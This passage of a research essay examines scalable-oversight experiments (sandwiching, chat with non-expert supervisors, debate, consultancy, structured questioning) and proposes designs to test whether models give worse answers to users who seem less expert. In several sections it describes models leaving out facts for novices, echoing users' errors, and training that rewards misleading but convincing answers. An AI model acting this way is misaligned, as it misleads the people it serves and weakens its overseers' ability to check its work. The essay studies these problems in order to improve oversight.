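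Park and colleagues did not check whether the matched answers were as correct or complete as the ordinary ones. The instructions for novices asked for simple explanations without unnecessary complexity, and a model could follow them by leaving out an important fact. Novices would struggle to notice this, and self-described novices asked about half the questions. The students' quiz results are another reason for caution. In each subject, novices averaged under 6 out of 9 on the quiz and the most expert group averaged above 7, but the two groups' ratings of the chatbot's helpfulness were much closer, at 5.8 and 6.4 out of 7. The quiz did not compare matched and ordinary answers, so it can't show whether matching helped anyone learn.

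Training a model on ratings like these would reward it for estimating the user's expertise and adjusting its answer to match. The ratings alone wouldn't stop it from leaving out facts when it adjusts.

Raters' knowledge of a subject also affects how easily a model's reasoning sways them. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared five annotators' judgements of long AI-written research reports with those of a language model. The annotators picked questions close to their expertise from an existing set in one condition, and wrote their own questions on topics they knew intimately in the other. The researchers then returned to 151 cases in which an annotator and the model had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant, and showed the annotator the model's reasons where these were available.

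In both conditions, annotators kept their own verdict about 15–17% of the time. The near-experts switched to the model's verdict more often, while annotators judging answers to their own questions more often called the disagreement a matter of opinion. This difference between the groups is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the test treats the 151 cases as independent when they came from 20 reports and a few people. Switching isn't necessarily a mistake, because the model may have been right. The disagreements were about relevance, so they are only indirect evidence of how raters respond to wrong factual answers. The result is consistent with Wen and colleagues' finding that a well-argued answer can win approval regardless of its merits.

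### Choices for people who collect ratings

The simplest protection against targeting is to keep information about the rater out of the prompt. Williams and colleagues point out that in most paid rating, the model has no information about who will judge its answer. The exception is when raters chat with the model themselves, as they also do in some oversight experiments. A developer can keep rater information out by having one person write the prompt and a randomly chosen other person rate the answers, and by leaving memory notes out of the training prompts. These steps don't help with answers that fool everybody. They also can't be applied to thumbs-up feedback, because the user's own words are the prompt, which makes that feedback safer as a guide to tone and format than to facts.

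Another option is to send each question to someone who can check the answer. Hwang and colleagues recommend matching raters to the purpose of the evaluation, with true experts for judgements that need deep knowledge and near-experts for imitating a general reader. Lay raters can still judge whether an explanation is clear. Extra time helps raters check an answer but may not be enough. The second reward model in the passage experiment was based on judgements from people without a time limit, and training on it still made the answers more misleading. Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. When Hwang and colleagues' annotators compared random pairs of reports, they agreed on which was better only 55% of the time.

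Routing can also bring the targeting problem back. If a company sends questions in clinical language to doctors and questions in everyday language to lay raters, everyday wording predicts a rater who is easier to fool, and training can favour worse answers for patients. Companies should choose raters by a question's subject, not its wording, so a patient's misspelled question about a drug should also go to a doctor.

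Finally, developers can compare approval with correctness for each group of users. This requires some questions with known answers, in the wording of each group, and ratings from before and after each round of training. For group $g$, the undeserved approval is

$$D_g = \Delta\text{approval}_g - \Delta\text{correctness}_g$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in percentage points over the round. If $D_g$ is large for every group, as it was overall in Wen and colleagues' experiments, raters are probably rewarding answers that sound right. If it is large for only one group, and that group's correctness has fallen behind the others', the model may have learned to respond to who is asking. The developer has to record which group each rater and prompt belongs to, but can store those labels separately so that they never enter a prompt. The test should include conversations like those used in training,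 because learned cues are most likely to show up there, and usually only the developer has them.

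## How non-expert oversight experiments work and what they assume

Besides rating finished answers, a supervisor can question a model directly and decide which of its answers to believe. Researchers study this kind of supervision because future models may know more than anyone available to check them. But an experiment on supervision needs someone who can tell whether it worked, and there may be no such person for the tasks that matter most.

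### Sandwiching

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed practising on tasks where today's models know more than most people but less than specialists. Researchers now call this design sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes how these experiments work. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts or expert writing. Once they are convinced they have succeeded, experts check the result and compare it with what the model does under expert supervision. The researchers then improve the method and try again. If a method starts to work on the first attempt across many different tasks, that is a reason to trust it on tasks no expert can check.

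Cotra's example was whether people with no medical training could get only appropriate medical advice from a model like GPT-3, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. Bowman and colleagues suggest that these users might ask the model the same question in many ways and accept only answers that it gives consistently and supports with sensible reasons.

The design relies on a distinction between what a model can do and what it does when asked. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as showing it a few examples, makes it perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable but performs badly when simply asked. By this standard, a model that answers a question correctly for an expert and wrongly for a novice has the ability but doesn't use it for the novice.

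### Ten people and an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues then ran a simplified version in which participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced experts. One task used questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit per question so that nobody could read the whole story. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model trained to be helpful.

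The researchers hired ten people through a data-labelling company, five for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then another 100 without it. They could ask the assistant whatever they liked, and a reset button cleared its memory of the conversation. After each question, they saw the correct answer. This helped them learn which tactics worked, but in real oversight nobody would have the correct answers.

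On each task, one person scored far higher without the assistant than the others did, with 84% on MMLU against an average of 57%, and 89% on QuALITY against 49%. Bowman and colleagues excluded both people because they also beat the model, so they didn't count as non-experts under the design. The exclusion is reasonable, but the researchers acknowledge that it makes it harder to see when the assistant doesn't help.

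| Who answered | MMLU (% correct) | QuALITY (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model, plain prompt | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The people who used the model scored about 10 points above its best automated result and about 18 points above its score with a plain prompt. These gains are large but imprecise. With four people answering the same 100 questions, the margin of error on their scores is somewhere between 4 and 8 points.

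The participants were also overconfident. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, their combined vote had the highest possible confidence, but only 81% of those answers were correct. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little to question them.

### A larger study with a less encouraging result

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) repeated the chat experiment with 192 people recruited online. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5 got exactly three of each person's four right when asked directly. Participants first guessed alone, then chatted with GPT-3.5 and answered again. They also received a list of the tactics that Bowman and colleagues' participants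 had found useful.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before chatting. They ended at 73% and the others at 69%, which was not a significant difference. Reading both arguments seemed to help on the questions where the model's direct answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

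In a second study, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each one, they read an answer that GPT-4 had written in advance, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also got a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%. Ten more people who had no AI help scored 73%. Online research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, which Recchia and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes.

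Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' data to see where the original gain came from. On MMLU, participants whose final answer was right had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those whose final answer was wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On QuALITY there was no clear difference. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people on MMLU may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. That would raise scores without anyone detecting the model's mistakes, and the gain would disappear as models come to know everything their supervisors know.

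Message counts are weak evidence for this, because hard questions invite long conversations. But a rough calculation also supports it. Suppose each person either knew an answer or guessed among the four options. To score 57.2% alone, they must have known about 43% of the answers, since guessing gets a quarter of the rest. If they answered those questions themselves and accepted the model's answer to everything else, they would have scored

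$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.756$$

or 75.6%. The real figure was 75.4%. The match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that people can tell what they know and that the model is no worse on the questions they don't know. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, almost five points below the real score. There, participants could ask the model for a quotation and search for it in the story, so checking probably did add something.

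### The baseline and the conversation

In the chat experiments, researchers compare the scores of people who question a model with the model's own score on a baseline prompt. The plain baseline prompts contained only the question, its options and a request for an answer. They gave no information about who was asking, so they amount to a no-profile condition.

Participants sent the model quite different messages. In one conversation that Bowman and colleagues printed, some messages used an examiner's wording and others a beginner's. The participant had an exam question about a clause in a property deed. They pasted in the exam text, reset the conversation, and asked what a negative covenant was, then an affirmative one, then "What's an easement?" A property lawyer would not need to ask these questions. After another reset, the participant pasted in the exam text with its answer options, and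 the model chose the right one.

The comparison assumes that the model is as accurate in these conversations as it is on the baseline prompt. To see why this matters, let $B$ be the model's accuracy on the baseline prompt, $N$ the accuracy of what it tells non-experts, and $P$ the non-experts' final accuracy. The reported result is $P - B$, which has two parts:

$$P - B = (P - N) + (N - B)$$

The first part is what people add or lose by judging the model's answers. The second is how the model's answers change when a non-expert asks the questions. Neither Bowman and colleagues nor Recchia and colleagues measured $N$, so their results can't be split into these two parts.

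Suppose that people keep 90% of the model's right answers and correct 30% of its wrong ones. (These numbers are invented.) If the model is right 75% of the time, they score

$$0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$$

and the protocol exactly matches the model. Now suppose that the model is right only 70% of the time when non-experts ask. People who judge just as well now score 72%. Against the baseline of 75%, supervision seems to have cost 3 points. Against the answers that people actually received, it added 2. A researcher who knew only the baseline would conclude that the protocol was harmful and might abandon it.

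The 4-point shortfall in Recchia and colleagues' first study is about this size, and the data include a hint that the model answered differently in conversation than at baseline. The researchers read all 72 conversations in which a participant got the right answer although the model had failed the baseline prompt. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer. Recchia and colleagues attributed this to chance and to differences in how people worded their prompts.

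Cases where the model's baseline answer was right but the participant's was wrong would be more useful for studying user-dependent quality. The 192 participants gave 768 answers, and the baseline answer was right for 576 of them. Given the overall accuracy of 71%, participants must have got about 100 of those 576 wrong. Either the model gave them the right answer and they rejected it, or it told them something different from its baseline answer. If most of these cases are of the second kind, participants judged better than their scores suggest. The transcripts should show which happened, but the researchers read only the 72 cases where participants were right and the baseline was wrong.

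$N$ and $B$ can differ for reasons other than the model's estimate of the user. Conversation lets a model reason at greater length, which can raise its accuracy. Bowman and colleagues' model gained about 8 points on both tasks when it reasoned step by step and kept the best of 20 attempts, and participants often asked it to reason in a similar way. Participants also noticed that the model went along with their misunderstandings, which would lower accuracy. An expert with fewer misunderstandings would get better answers even if the model didn't estimate anyone's expertise.

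Whether $N - B$ belongs in the protocol's score depends on the experiment's aim. It belongs there if the aim is to predict how one model will perform with one group of people. If the people who will oversee powerful models are also non-experts, and models give non-experts worse answers, then the protocol really is worse in use. But most of these experiments aim to learn whether people can judge a model with more knowledge than they have, and for that purpose $N - B$ should be excluded. Poor judgment and worse answers also need different remedies. Training people to judge better doesn't help if the model has left out the fact they need, but a change to the prompt might easily fix that.

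### Why consistency checks may not help

Many of the tactics in these experiments are meant to expose contradictions. Participants asked the model about each option as a separate true-or-false question, reset it, and asked again. In 40 of the 72 successful conversations in Recchia and colleagues' study, participants got the model to contradict itself or combined what they learned from several lines of questioning.

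Resetting the conversation and asking again works when a model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. It works less well when the mistakes depend on who is asking, because the reset deletes the earlier messages but the next one comes from someone with the same vocabulary and spelling. If the model reliably gives a wrong answer to people who write that way, it will repeat the answer after every reset, and the supervisor will take the repetition as a sign that the answer is true. The strategy of having lay people accept only the medical advice that a model gives consistently has the same weakness.

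Pasting in the exam question partly avoids the problem because it removes the supervisor's wording. But this requires a question that someone has already written well, which a supervisor of a powerful model would rarely have.

### Expert checks and scripted questions

A model or protocol can also look better than it is when the quality of the model's answers depends on who is asking. In a full sandwiching experiment, experts decide at the end whether the non-experts succeeded. If the experts do this by asking the model their own questions in professional language, they learn only how well it answers experts. Suppose non-experts have trained a model to give medical advice, and it is right 95% of the time for doctors and 85% for patients. Doctors who test it themselves will approve it based on the 95% accuracy they see, but patients will get answers that are right only 85% of the time.

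Bowman and colleagues avoided this by using answer keys to grade the non-experts' final answers, which depend on what the model told them. When experts take part, they can avoid it too by grading transcripts of the model's answers to non-experts before asking the model anything themselves.

Scripted questions cause a similar problem. Researchers may give participants prepared questions to send so that everyone has the same experience. Recchia and colleagues' interface had a button that sent the original question to the model, and their instructions encouraged very detailed and precise questions. Both are sensible ways to help participants, but they also replace a novice's wording with an examiner's. If real supervisors will write their own questions, scores from scripted ones probably overestimate how well they will do.

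In Singh and colleagues' stricter comparison, the gap between patients' and clinicians' voices was 6.5 points, which gives some idea of the size of this effect. Frontier models may lose less, but a 6.5-point error would be larger than the 4-point gap between Recchia and colleagues' participants and their model.

The participants in these experiments are probably not the people who get the worst answers from models. Of the 116 people in Recchia and colleagues' second study, including the ten without AI help, 88 had at least a bachelor's degree and 106 described their English as advanced or native-level. They knew little about surgery or Lojban but could write a clear question. The largest gaps in earlier tests involved people with little schooling and poor English, so the error from worse answers in existing oversight experiments is probably a few points at most. An error of that size could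 change the sign of a 4-point result, but it could not explain all of Bowman and colleagues' gain on either task.

### How other designs compare

Other designs vary in how much they reveal to the model about the supervisor.

| Design | What the model receives from or about the supervisor | Exposure to user-dependent quality |
|---|---|---|
| Free chat | Everything the supervisor types since the last reset | High |
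| Answers written in advance | Nothing | None |
| Debate or consultancy with a human judge | Nothing, unless the judge can ask questions or the instructions describe the judge | Depends on the set-up |
| Debate or consultancy with a weak AI judge | At most, text written by another model | Little, and not comparable with people |
| Training on weak labels | Labels only | None during supervision |
| Structured questions | An opening request, choices, and admissions of not knowing | Moderate |

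Recchia and colleagues' second study used answers written in advance. Everybody read the same text, so any differences in their results must have come from the participants. In the later of its two groups, people with native-level English were better at putting a high probability on the right answer. This finding is exploratory and didn't appear in the main analysis, but it can only come from how people read and researched. In a chat experiment, the same finding could mean that the model gave better answers to fluent writers.

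Answers written in advance still depend on the prompt that produced them. If a researcher wrote that prompt in a specialist's language, every participant would receive the kind of answer a specialist would get, and the study would have the same flaw as one with scripted questions.

In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Researchers hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. In consultancy, a common baseline, a single model argues for one answer. Researchers usually assign it the right answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it prefers. Recchia and colleagues ran two studies that are both close to open consultancy. In 2025, they knew of no published oversight protocol that had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

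If the judge only reads the arguments, the model cannot learn how much the judge knows. Some set-ups let the judge ask questions, which can reveal this. According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan and colleagues compared consultancy with and without questions from the judge in 2024 and found little difference. That result is mildly reassuring, since a model that gave worse information to naive questioners should do worse when judges can ask questions. But a consultant that has to argue for an assigned answer already gives one-sided information, so the comparison is a poor test of whether answer quality depends on the user.

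Debate might offer some protection. If one copy of the model leaves out a technical fact because the judge seems to be a beginner, its opponent has a reason to mention it. This would not work if both copies took the judge for a beginner and stuck to simple arguments. The side with the truth would then be at a disadvantage whenever the truth depended on a technical detail. I don't know of any test of this, so it remains a guess.

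Many researchers replace the human judge with a weaker language model, which is cheaper and makes large comparisons possible. Kenton and colleagues did this in 2024 across many tasks. As Recchia and colleagues describe the results, debate had no consistent overall advantage over open consultancy, but judges did better with debate when the stronger model was wrong. Studies like this can show which protocol is better for a judge that knows less, but not how a model would respond to a person who knows less, because an AI judge's messages, if it sends any, contain no signs of schooling or nationality beyond those the researchers add.

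Training on weak labels involves no conversation. A weaker model labels a set of examples, and researchers train a stronger model on those labels to see whether it outperforms its supervisor. The stronger model gets no information about who produced the labels, so it can't adjust its answers to the supervisor. It can still learn the supervisor's mistakes, as it can when trained on human ratings.

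### Steering a model with multiple-choice questions

A more recent design reduces how much the supervisor has to write. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026), a non-expert asks for a website, such as a platform for sharing recipes, in a sentence or two. The model breaks the project into a tree of smaller decisions and goes through them one by one, asking the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also reply "DontCare" or "DontKnow", and gives a confidence score with each decision. After each topic, the model summarises the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree. At the end, it writes a requirements document that a developer would build from.

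To score the documents, the researchers described 37 real websites in detail and treated each description as what the user really wanted. A language model checked what share of the requirements each document met.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
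| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The headline improvement of 54% is the rise from 0.359 to 0.554 with Gemini. Structured questions added 17 points for GPT-5, 9 for Gemini and 2 for Claude, compared with the better of the two alternatives for each model.

Most of the users were simulated. DeepSeek-R1 played the non-expert after the team found that GPT-5 and a Claude model did not answer "DontCare" or "DontKnow" in that role. On test questions where human annotators agreed with one another, DeepSeek-R1 matched their answer 68% of the time. The only real non-expert in the study worked through ten cases, and the documents improved as this person answered more questions. This result is promising, but it comes from one person, and the study did not compare it with free conversation on the same ten cases.

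Structured questions hide much of what a novice would normally reveal. A reply of "ABD" contains no grammar and doesn't show whether the person could have explained the choice. But the design still gives the model cues about the user's expertise. The model is instructed to treat "DontKnow" as a probable sign that the question was too technical, and to give more guidance to users with low confidence. If the user replies "DontCare", it should skip the topic or approach it from another angle.

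Novices need extra explanation. Skipping a topic is riskier, since a novice's lack of interest may come only from not knowing why the topic matters. The instructions partly guard against this by asking for an advanced and complete plan, so the plan can still include a feature even if the question about it was skipped.

When users can only choose among the options a model offers, they may also not notice what it has left out. In one case, the real user wanted a tool to monitor how fast a website loads in different countries, and accepted the model's recommendation on two of three questions. The target description included a command-line tool for technical staff and a way for other software to fetch the data, but the finished document included neither. The published extract shows only part of the conversation, and the model might have left these out for any user. But a model might also leave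 out technical options because it took its user for a beginner.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the model that asks the questions, using only the share of "DontCare" replies as a penalty. This raised the score with GPT-5 from 0.616 to 0.629. The training would reward a model equally for asking about things that matter to the user and for avoiding subjects novices find dull, such as security. The small overall gain doesn't show which happened.

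### An experiment that seems to be missing

There appears to be no oversight experiment that varied how expert the supervisor seemed to the model while keeping the task and protocol the same, though a limited search of papers since mid-2025 may have missed one. The nearest match is *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026), in which the judges are 32 simulated people labelled as experts, intermediates or novices. The judges also differ in job, age, region and personality. For example, one novice is a 62-year-old retired nurse from Latin America, and one expert is a 30-year-old physicist from Europe. A difference between novices and experts could therefore come from any of these traits. It would also be weak evidence about how human supervisors fare, because all the judges are language models.

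## Separating what overseers cannot judge from what the model does not tell them

An experimenter can measure how much of a non-expert's poor result comes from the model by varying how expert the questioner seems separately from how expert the judge is. Half the participants know the subject and half don't. Within each half, researchers randomly assign whether the model receives messages that sound like a novice's or an expert's, which makes four groups.

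A program between the participant and the model can rewrite each message, changing the vocabulary, spelling and stated background but keeping the facts. It should rewrite messages in all four groups, even if that means turning one novice's message into another novice's message, so that any damage from rewriting affects every group. Participants read the model's replies and choose an answer, which the researchers mark against a key. The table shows invented results, as percentages of correct answers.

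| Who judges | Model receives a novice voice | Model receives an expert voice |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 62 | 70 |
| Experts | 78 | 90 |

Most comparisons would include only two of these groups, the non-experts who sound like novices (62%) and the experts who sound like experts (90%). Zhou and colleagues, who designed the structured questions for planning websites, describe the gap between non-expert and expert supervision as a measure of how well an oversight method works. A researcher with only those two figures might blame the whole 28-point gap on the non-experts' judgement.

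The other two groups make it possible to split the gap, but the split depends on which factor changes first:

$$28 = \underbrace{(70-62)}_{\text{voice: }8} + \underbrace{(90-70)}_{\text{judge: }20} = \underbrace{(78-62)}_{\text{judge: }16} + \underbrace{(90-78)}_{\text{voice: }12}$$

Both splits are correct. They differ because an expert voice adds 12 points for expert judges but only 8 for non-experts. This 4-point difference is the interaction, and if it were zero, the order wouldn't matter.

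Each number is useful for a different decision. A company that must rely on non-expert supervisors would gain 8 points by hiding their inexperience from the model. Hiring experts would add 16 points if the model still treated everyone as a novice. Experts lose 12 points when the model takes them for novices. Non-experts fall 20 points short of experts when the model answers both as experts, and this gap is closest to what most oversight experiments try to measure. In this example, the supervisors account for 16 to 20 points and the voice for 8 to 12.

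The interaction has at least two possible causes. Answers to questions asked in an expert voice may contain extra details that only experts can use. They may also be harder to read, which would offset some of what non-experts gain from better information. Marking the model's replies as well as the participants' final answers would help identify the cause. If the replies improved equally for both groups of judges, non-experts must have made less use of the improvement.

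Experts may do better because they judge answers well or because they ask better questions, and even this design does not separate the two effects in the 16 points.

### Giving experts the non-experts' transcripts

The full experiment is expensive, partly because experts have to hold their own conversations with the model. In a cheaper design, experts answer the same questions using transcripts of the non-experts' conversations. Both groups see the same replies from the model, so differences in the model's replies can't explain a difference in their scores.

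Suppose the experts score 74% this way, another invented figure. Non-experts scored 62% with the same replies, so 12 points of the 28-point gap come from judging. The other 16 come from differences in what experts ask and how the model answers them. The full experiment could divide those 16 too. Experts who asked their own questions in a novice voice scored 78%, so better questions would account for about 4 points and sounding like an expert for 12.

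Psychologists call a similar arrangement a yoked control. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement*, a trial of help in a learning game, explains the method. One member of each pair gets help tailored to their needs, and the other gets the same help whether or not it suits them. If the first learns more, the tailoring caused the difference. The help may still suit the second person if the two happen to have the same needs. Likewise, in an oversight experiment, an expert who would have asked the same questions as the non-expert loses nothing by reading the transcript, so that pair shows no benefit from asking.

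Reading a conversation also differs from having one, so the experiment needs some non-experts who read other non-experts' transcripts. If they score 60% where the original participants scored 62%, reading lowers scores by about 2 points, and the experts' 74% is probably a little low too. Matching the readers to the original participants helps with this control. *An In Vivo Study of Self-Regulated Study Sequencing in Introductory Psychology Courses* gave each student in the control group the sequence of problems chosen by another student, matched on scores in an earlier test.

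The interface should otherwise stay the same. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of how chatbots affect people's values, compared live conversations with a fixed AI response, which was the same for everyone assigned a given dilemma. The researchers kept the layout and the assistant's label and removed only the box for typing. But they combined material from several companies' models to write the fixed response, so its content differed from the live conversations. Using real transcripts would avoid that difference.

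Readers may also skim. In *Support for learning under naturalistic conditions*, people had to reread and retype the exact sentences an earlier participant had written. An oversight experiment could ask readers to copy out the passage they based their answer on.

Researchers can also do the reverse and give non-experts the conversations that experts had with the model. If the non-experts do no better with these than with their own, better answers from the model wouldn't help them much, and training them to judge would be a better use of money.

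### Replaying participants' own words

The transcripts show that non-experts received worse answers but not why. To find out, researchers can rerun the model-alone baseline with the participants' messages in place of the exam text, which requires no new participants.

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) compared two image generators, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the newer DALL-E 3. People got better results with DALL-E 3, either because the model was better, because they wrote different prompts for it, or both. The study replayed prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. Since the prompts hadn't changed, the improvement over DALL-E 2 in this test was due to the model. The remaining 48% of the total improvement was due to the different prompts people wrote for DALL-E 3.

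An oversight experiment can similarly send the model the exam text, the participant's message, and a neutral rewrite of that message. The Oxford trial did not include the rewrite. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on the exam text, 70% on the message and 73% on the rewrite. The seven-point gap between the exam text and the rewrite then comes from what the participant left out or changed, and at most three points come from how the message sounded. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes how patients often leave out essential clinical context, so the first gap may be large in medicine.

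A participant's wording can also improve the model's answers. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which people using a model correctly answered exam questions that the model alone got right less than 10% of the time. The model had given the person the right answer in 49% of these conversations with GPT-4o and 43% with Llama-3.1-8b. Researchers should therefore count the questions where the replay improved the answer as well as those where it made the answer worse.

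One replay of each message is too few, because a model can reach different conclusions from identical text. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and questions about them. When they asked the same question twice, the two answers agreed about the direction of the evidence 76.2% of the time. When one question asked whether a treatment worked and the other whether it didn't, agreement was 72.0%. So about 24 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement appear even when the wording stays the same. They found no significant difference in this framing effect between technical and plain-language questions.

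Conversations with several messages are harder to replay, because each later message responds to the model's previous reply. Researchers can send the participant's first message to the model unchanged. For each later message, they can keep the original conversation up to that point and regenerate only the next reply.

Replays can also show whether the model is reacting to the person or to the person's mistakes. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked a set of items and then consulted an assistant. The assistant gave better advice to people whose first ranking was more accurate (regression coefficient 0.478, 95% interval 0.125 to 0.831). It also repeated some of the participants' errors, and the people whose errors it repeated did worse in the end. Because novices make more errors, an experimenter could easily mistake this pattern for a response to perceived expertise.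 Replaying the messages without the participant's guesses would separate the two explanations. If the answers improve, the model was following the guesses rather than responding to perceived expertise.

### Assigning a background at random

Researchers can also leave participants' messages unchanged and randomly assign each participant a hidden line in the prompt, such as "The user is a property lawyer" or "The user has no legal training", or no line at all. The groups should then be about equally skilled and ask similar questions, so any difference in their scores beyond chance must come from the line. This design needs only non-experts and directly estimates the 8-point effect of voice on them. Researchers should tell participants about the hidden line afterwards, since it may have led the model to give some of them worse answers.

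The weakness is that participants' own messages may contradict the hidden line. For example, a participant whom the prompt describes as a property lawyer may ask what an easement is. Models may also represent a stated background differently from one that a user reveals in passing, as Holmov and colleagues' probes suggested. A small effect from the hidden line is therefore weak evidence that a novice's natural writing has a small effect.

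Recruitment can hide the effect too. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) screened participants for prompt-writing skill and engineered its assistant so that differences in correctness wouldn't affect the results. Both choices suited a study of how people's conversations with an assistant relate to their later work without it. In a study of whether models answer non-experts worse, the screening would exclude the people whose writing most clearly marks them as novices, and an assistant that is equally correct for everybody would remove the effect. Such an assistant would still be a good way to measure overseers' judgement alone.

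### How many people this takes

To detect a difference between two proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent answers. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 62% against 70%,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.2356 + 0.2100)}{0.08^2} \approx 546$$

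Answers from the same person aren't independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person answers $m$ questions and answers from the same person correlate at $\rho$, the number of answers needed rises by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 20 questions each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is $1 + 19 \times 0.05 = 1.95$. Each group then needs about 1,065 answers from 54 participants, for a total of 108 participants across the two groups of non-experts.

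The correlation is a guess until a pilot study measures it, and it strongly affects how many people are needed. At 0.15, each group needs 106 people. Adding questions helps less and less. At a correlation of 0.05, each group still needs 38 people if each person answers 50 questions, and at least 28 however many questions they answer. An experiment with four or five people per task, like that of Bowman and colleagues, can't reliably detect an 8-point effect of voice. Neither could the first study by Recchia and colleagues, which had about 384 answers in each of two groups and so had roughly a 60% chance of detecting a difference between 62% and 70%.

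Experts are expensive, but fewer are needed because the expected difference between their two groups is larger. For 78% against 90%, the same formula gives 143 independent answers, or about 14 experts per group answering 20 questions each. With so few experts, one unusual person could affect the result, so a careful experimenter would recruit more.

The interaction is much harder to measure because its uncertainty comes from all four groups. Detecting an interaction of 4 points would take about 3,500 independent answers, or roughly 340 people, per group. In most experiments, researchers should report the interaction with its margin of error and not expect to show that it exists.

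Researchers could save money by giving every participant both voices, with ten questions in each and a new conversation for every question. About 52 non-experts in total would then be enough, instead of 108, because differences in skill between people cancel out. This works only if the voice affects everyone about equally and what people learn in one condition doesn't help them in the other. Researchers should randomise the order of the questions and voices.

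### What can go wrong, and how to check

The rewriting program may add information. In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, Majurski and Matuszek (2026) had one model rewrite questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, using background material that didn't contain the answers. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on a subset of the test rose from 14% to 37%. A rewriter with its own knowledge of the subject could raise the scores in the expert-voice groups, and the experimenter would mistakenly attribute the gain to the voice.

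A model told to preserve a message's meaning while rewriting it may still change that meaning. In *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) told models to keep the user's intent while rewriting real WildChat messages that had led to dissatisfied replies from users. Some messages were so vague that any clearer version required assumptions. In *Rephrase and Respond* (2023), a study of much older models, GPT-3.5 took "even month" to mean a month with an even number of days. Changing the vocabulary can also change the task. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that "highest" and "chance" were five times more frequent in prompts written by people than in those written by AI, while "expected" and "value" were seven times more frequent in the AI's. Rewriting "the highest chance of winning" as "the highest expected value" changes the basis for the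 choice.

The same-answer check for rewritten test questions also works here, but participants write their messages during the experiment, so the researchers can't check them in advance. They can instead test the rewriter on transcripts from a pilot study and require it to list every assumption it makes, as Sarkar and colleagues did. After the experiment, readers who don't know which group a message came from can count the added facts in a sample from each group.

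They should also include a group whose messages go to the model unchanged, because rewriting can affect accuracy even when the task stays the same. In *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026), eight models averaged 56.0% on the original problems and 69.6% with the kind of rewrite that suited each model best. The models did worse on free paraphrases than on the originals.

The model may also ignore the user's assigned background, in which case finding no difference between groups would not show whether perceived expertise matters. To check, researchers can copy each finished conversation and ask the model in the copy how much the user seems to know. If the model took in the background, its average answer should differ between the groups. Single answers are unreliable, as Cao and Huang found with GPT-4o, so researchers need to sample several from each copy.

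Another option is to compare the model's estimate with what participants report about themselves, but this requires varied participants. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* made this comparison, but all 19 of its participants had at least a college degree, so its results can't show whether a model recognises someone with little schooling.

If the model registers the background in only half the conversations, an 8-point effect shrinks to about 4 points, and detecting it takes about 2,250 independent answers per group instead of 546. The main analysis should still keep everyone in their assigned group. Dropping the conversations in which the model guessed wrong would undo the random assignment, because the participants left in the expert-voice group would tend to be those who already sounded like experts.

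Participants may change how they write during the conversation. A novice who reads three replies about restrictive covenants will probably start to use the term, and by the fifth message may sound much like a law student. A hidden line at the start of the conversation then has less effect, and the two groups become more alike. Raters who don't know which group a participant is in can score each message for apparent expertise, and researchers can compare the groups' scores message by message. They can also analyse the model's first reply separately, before its vocabulary has influenced the participant's. This second check won't work in an experiment that relies on natural wording if everyone sends the same opening message, as they did in the live conversations for *Deflecting the Value Compass*.

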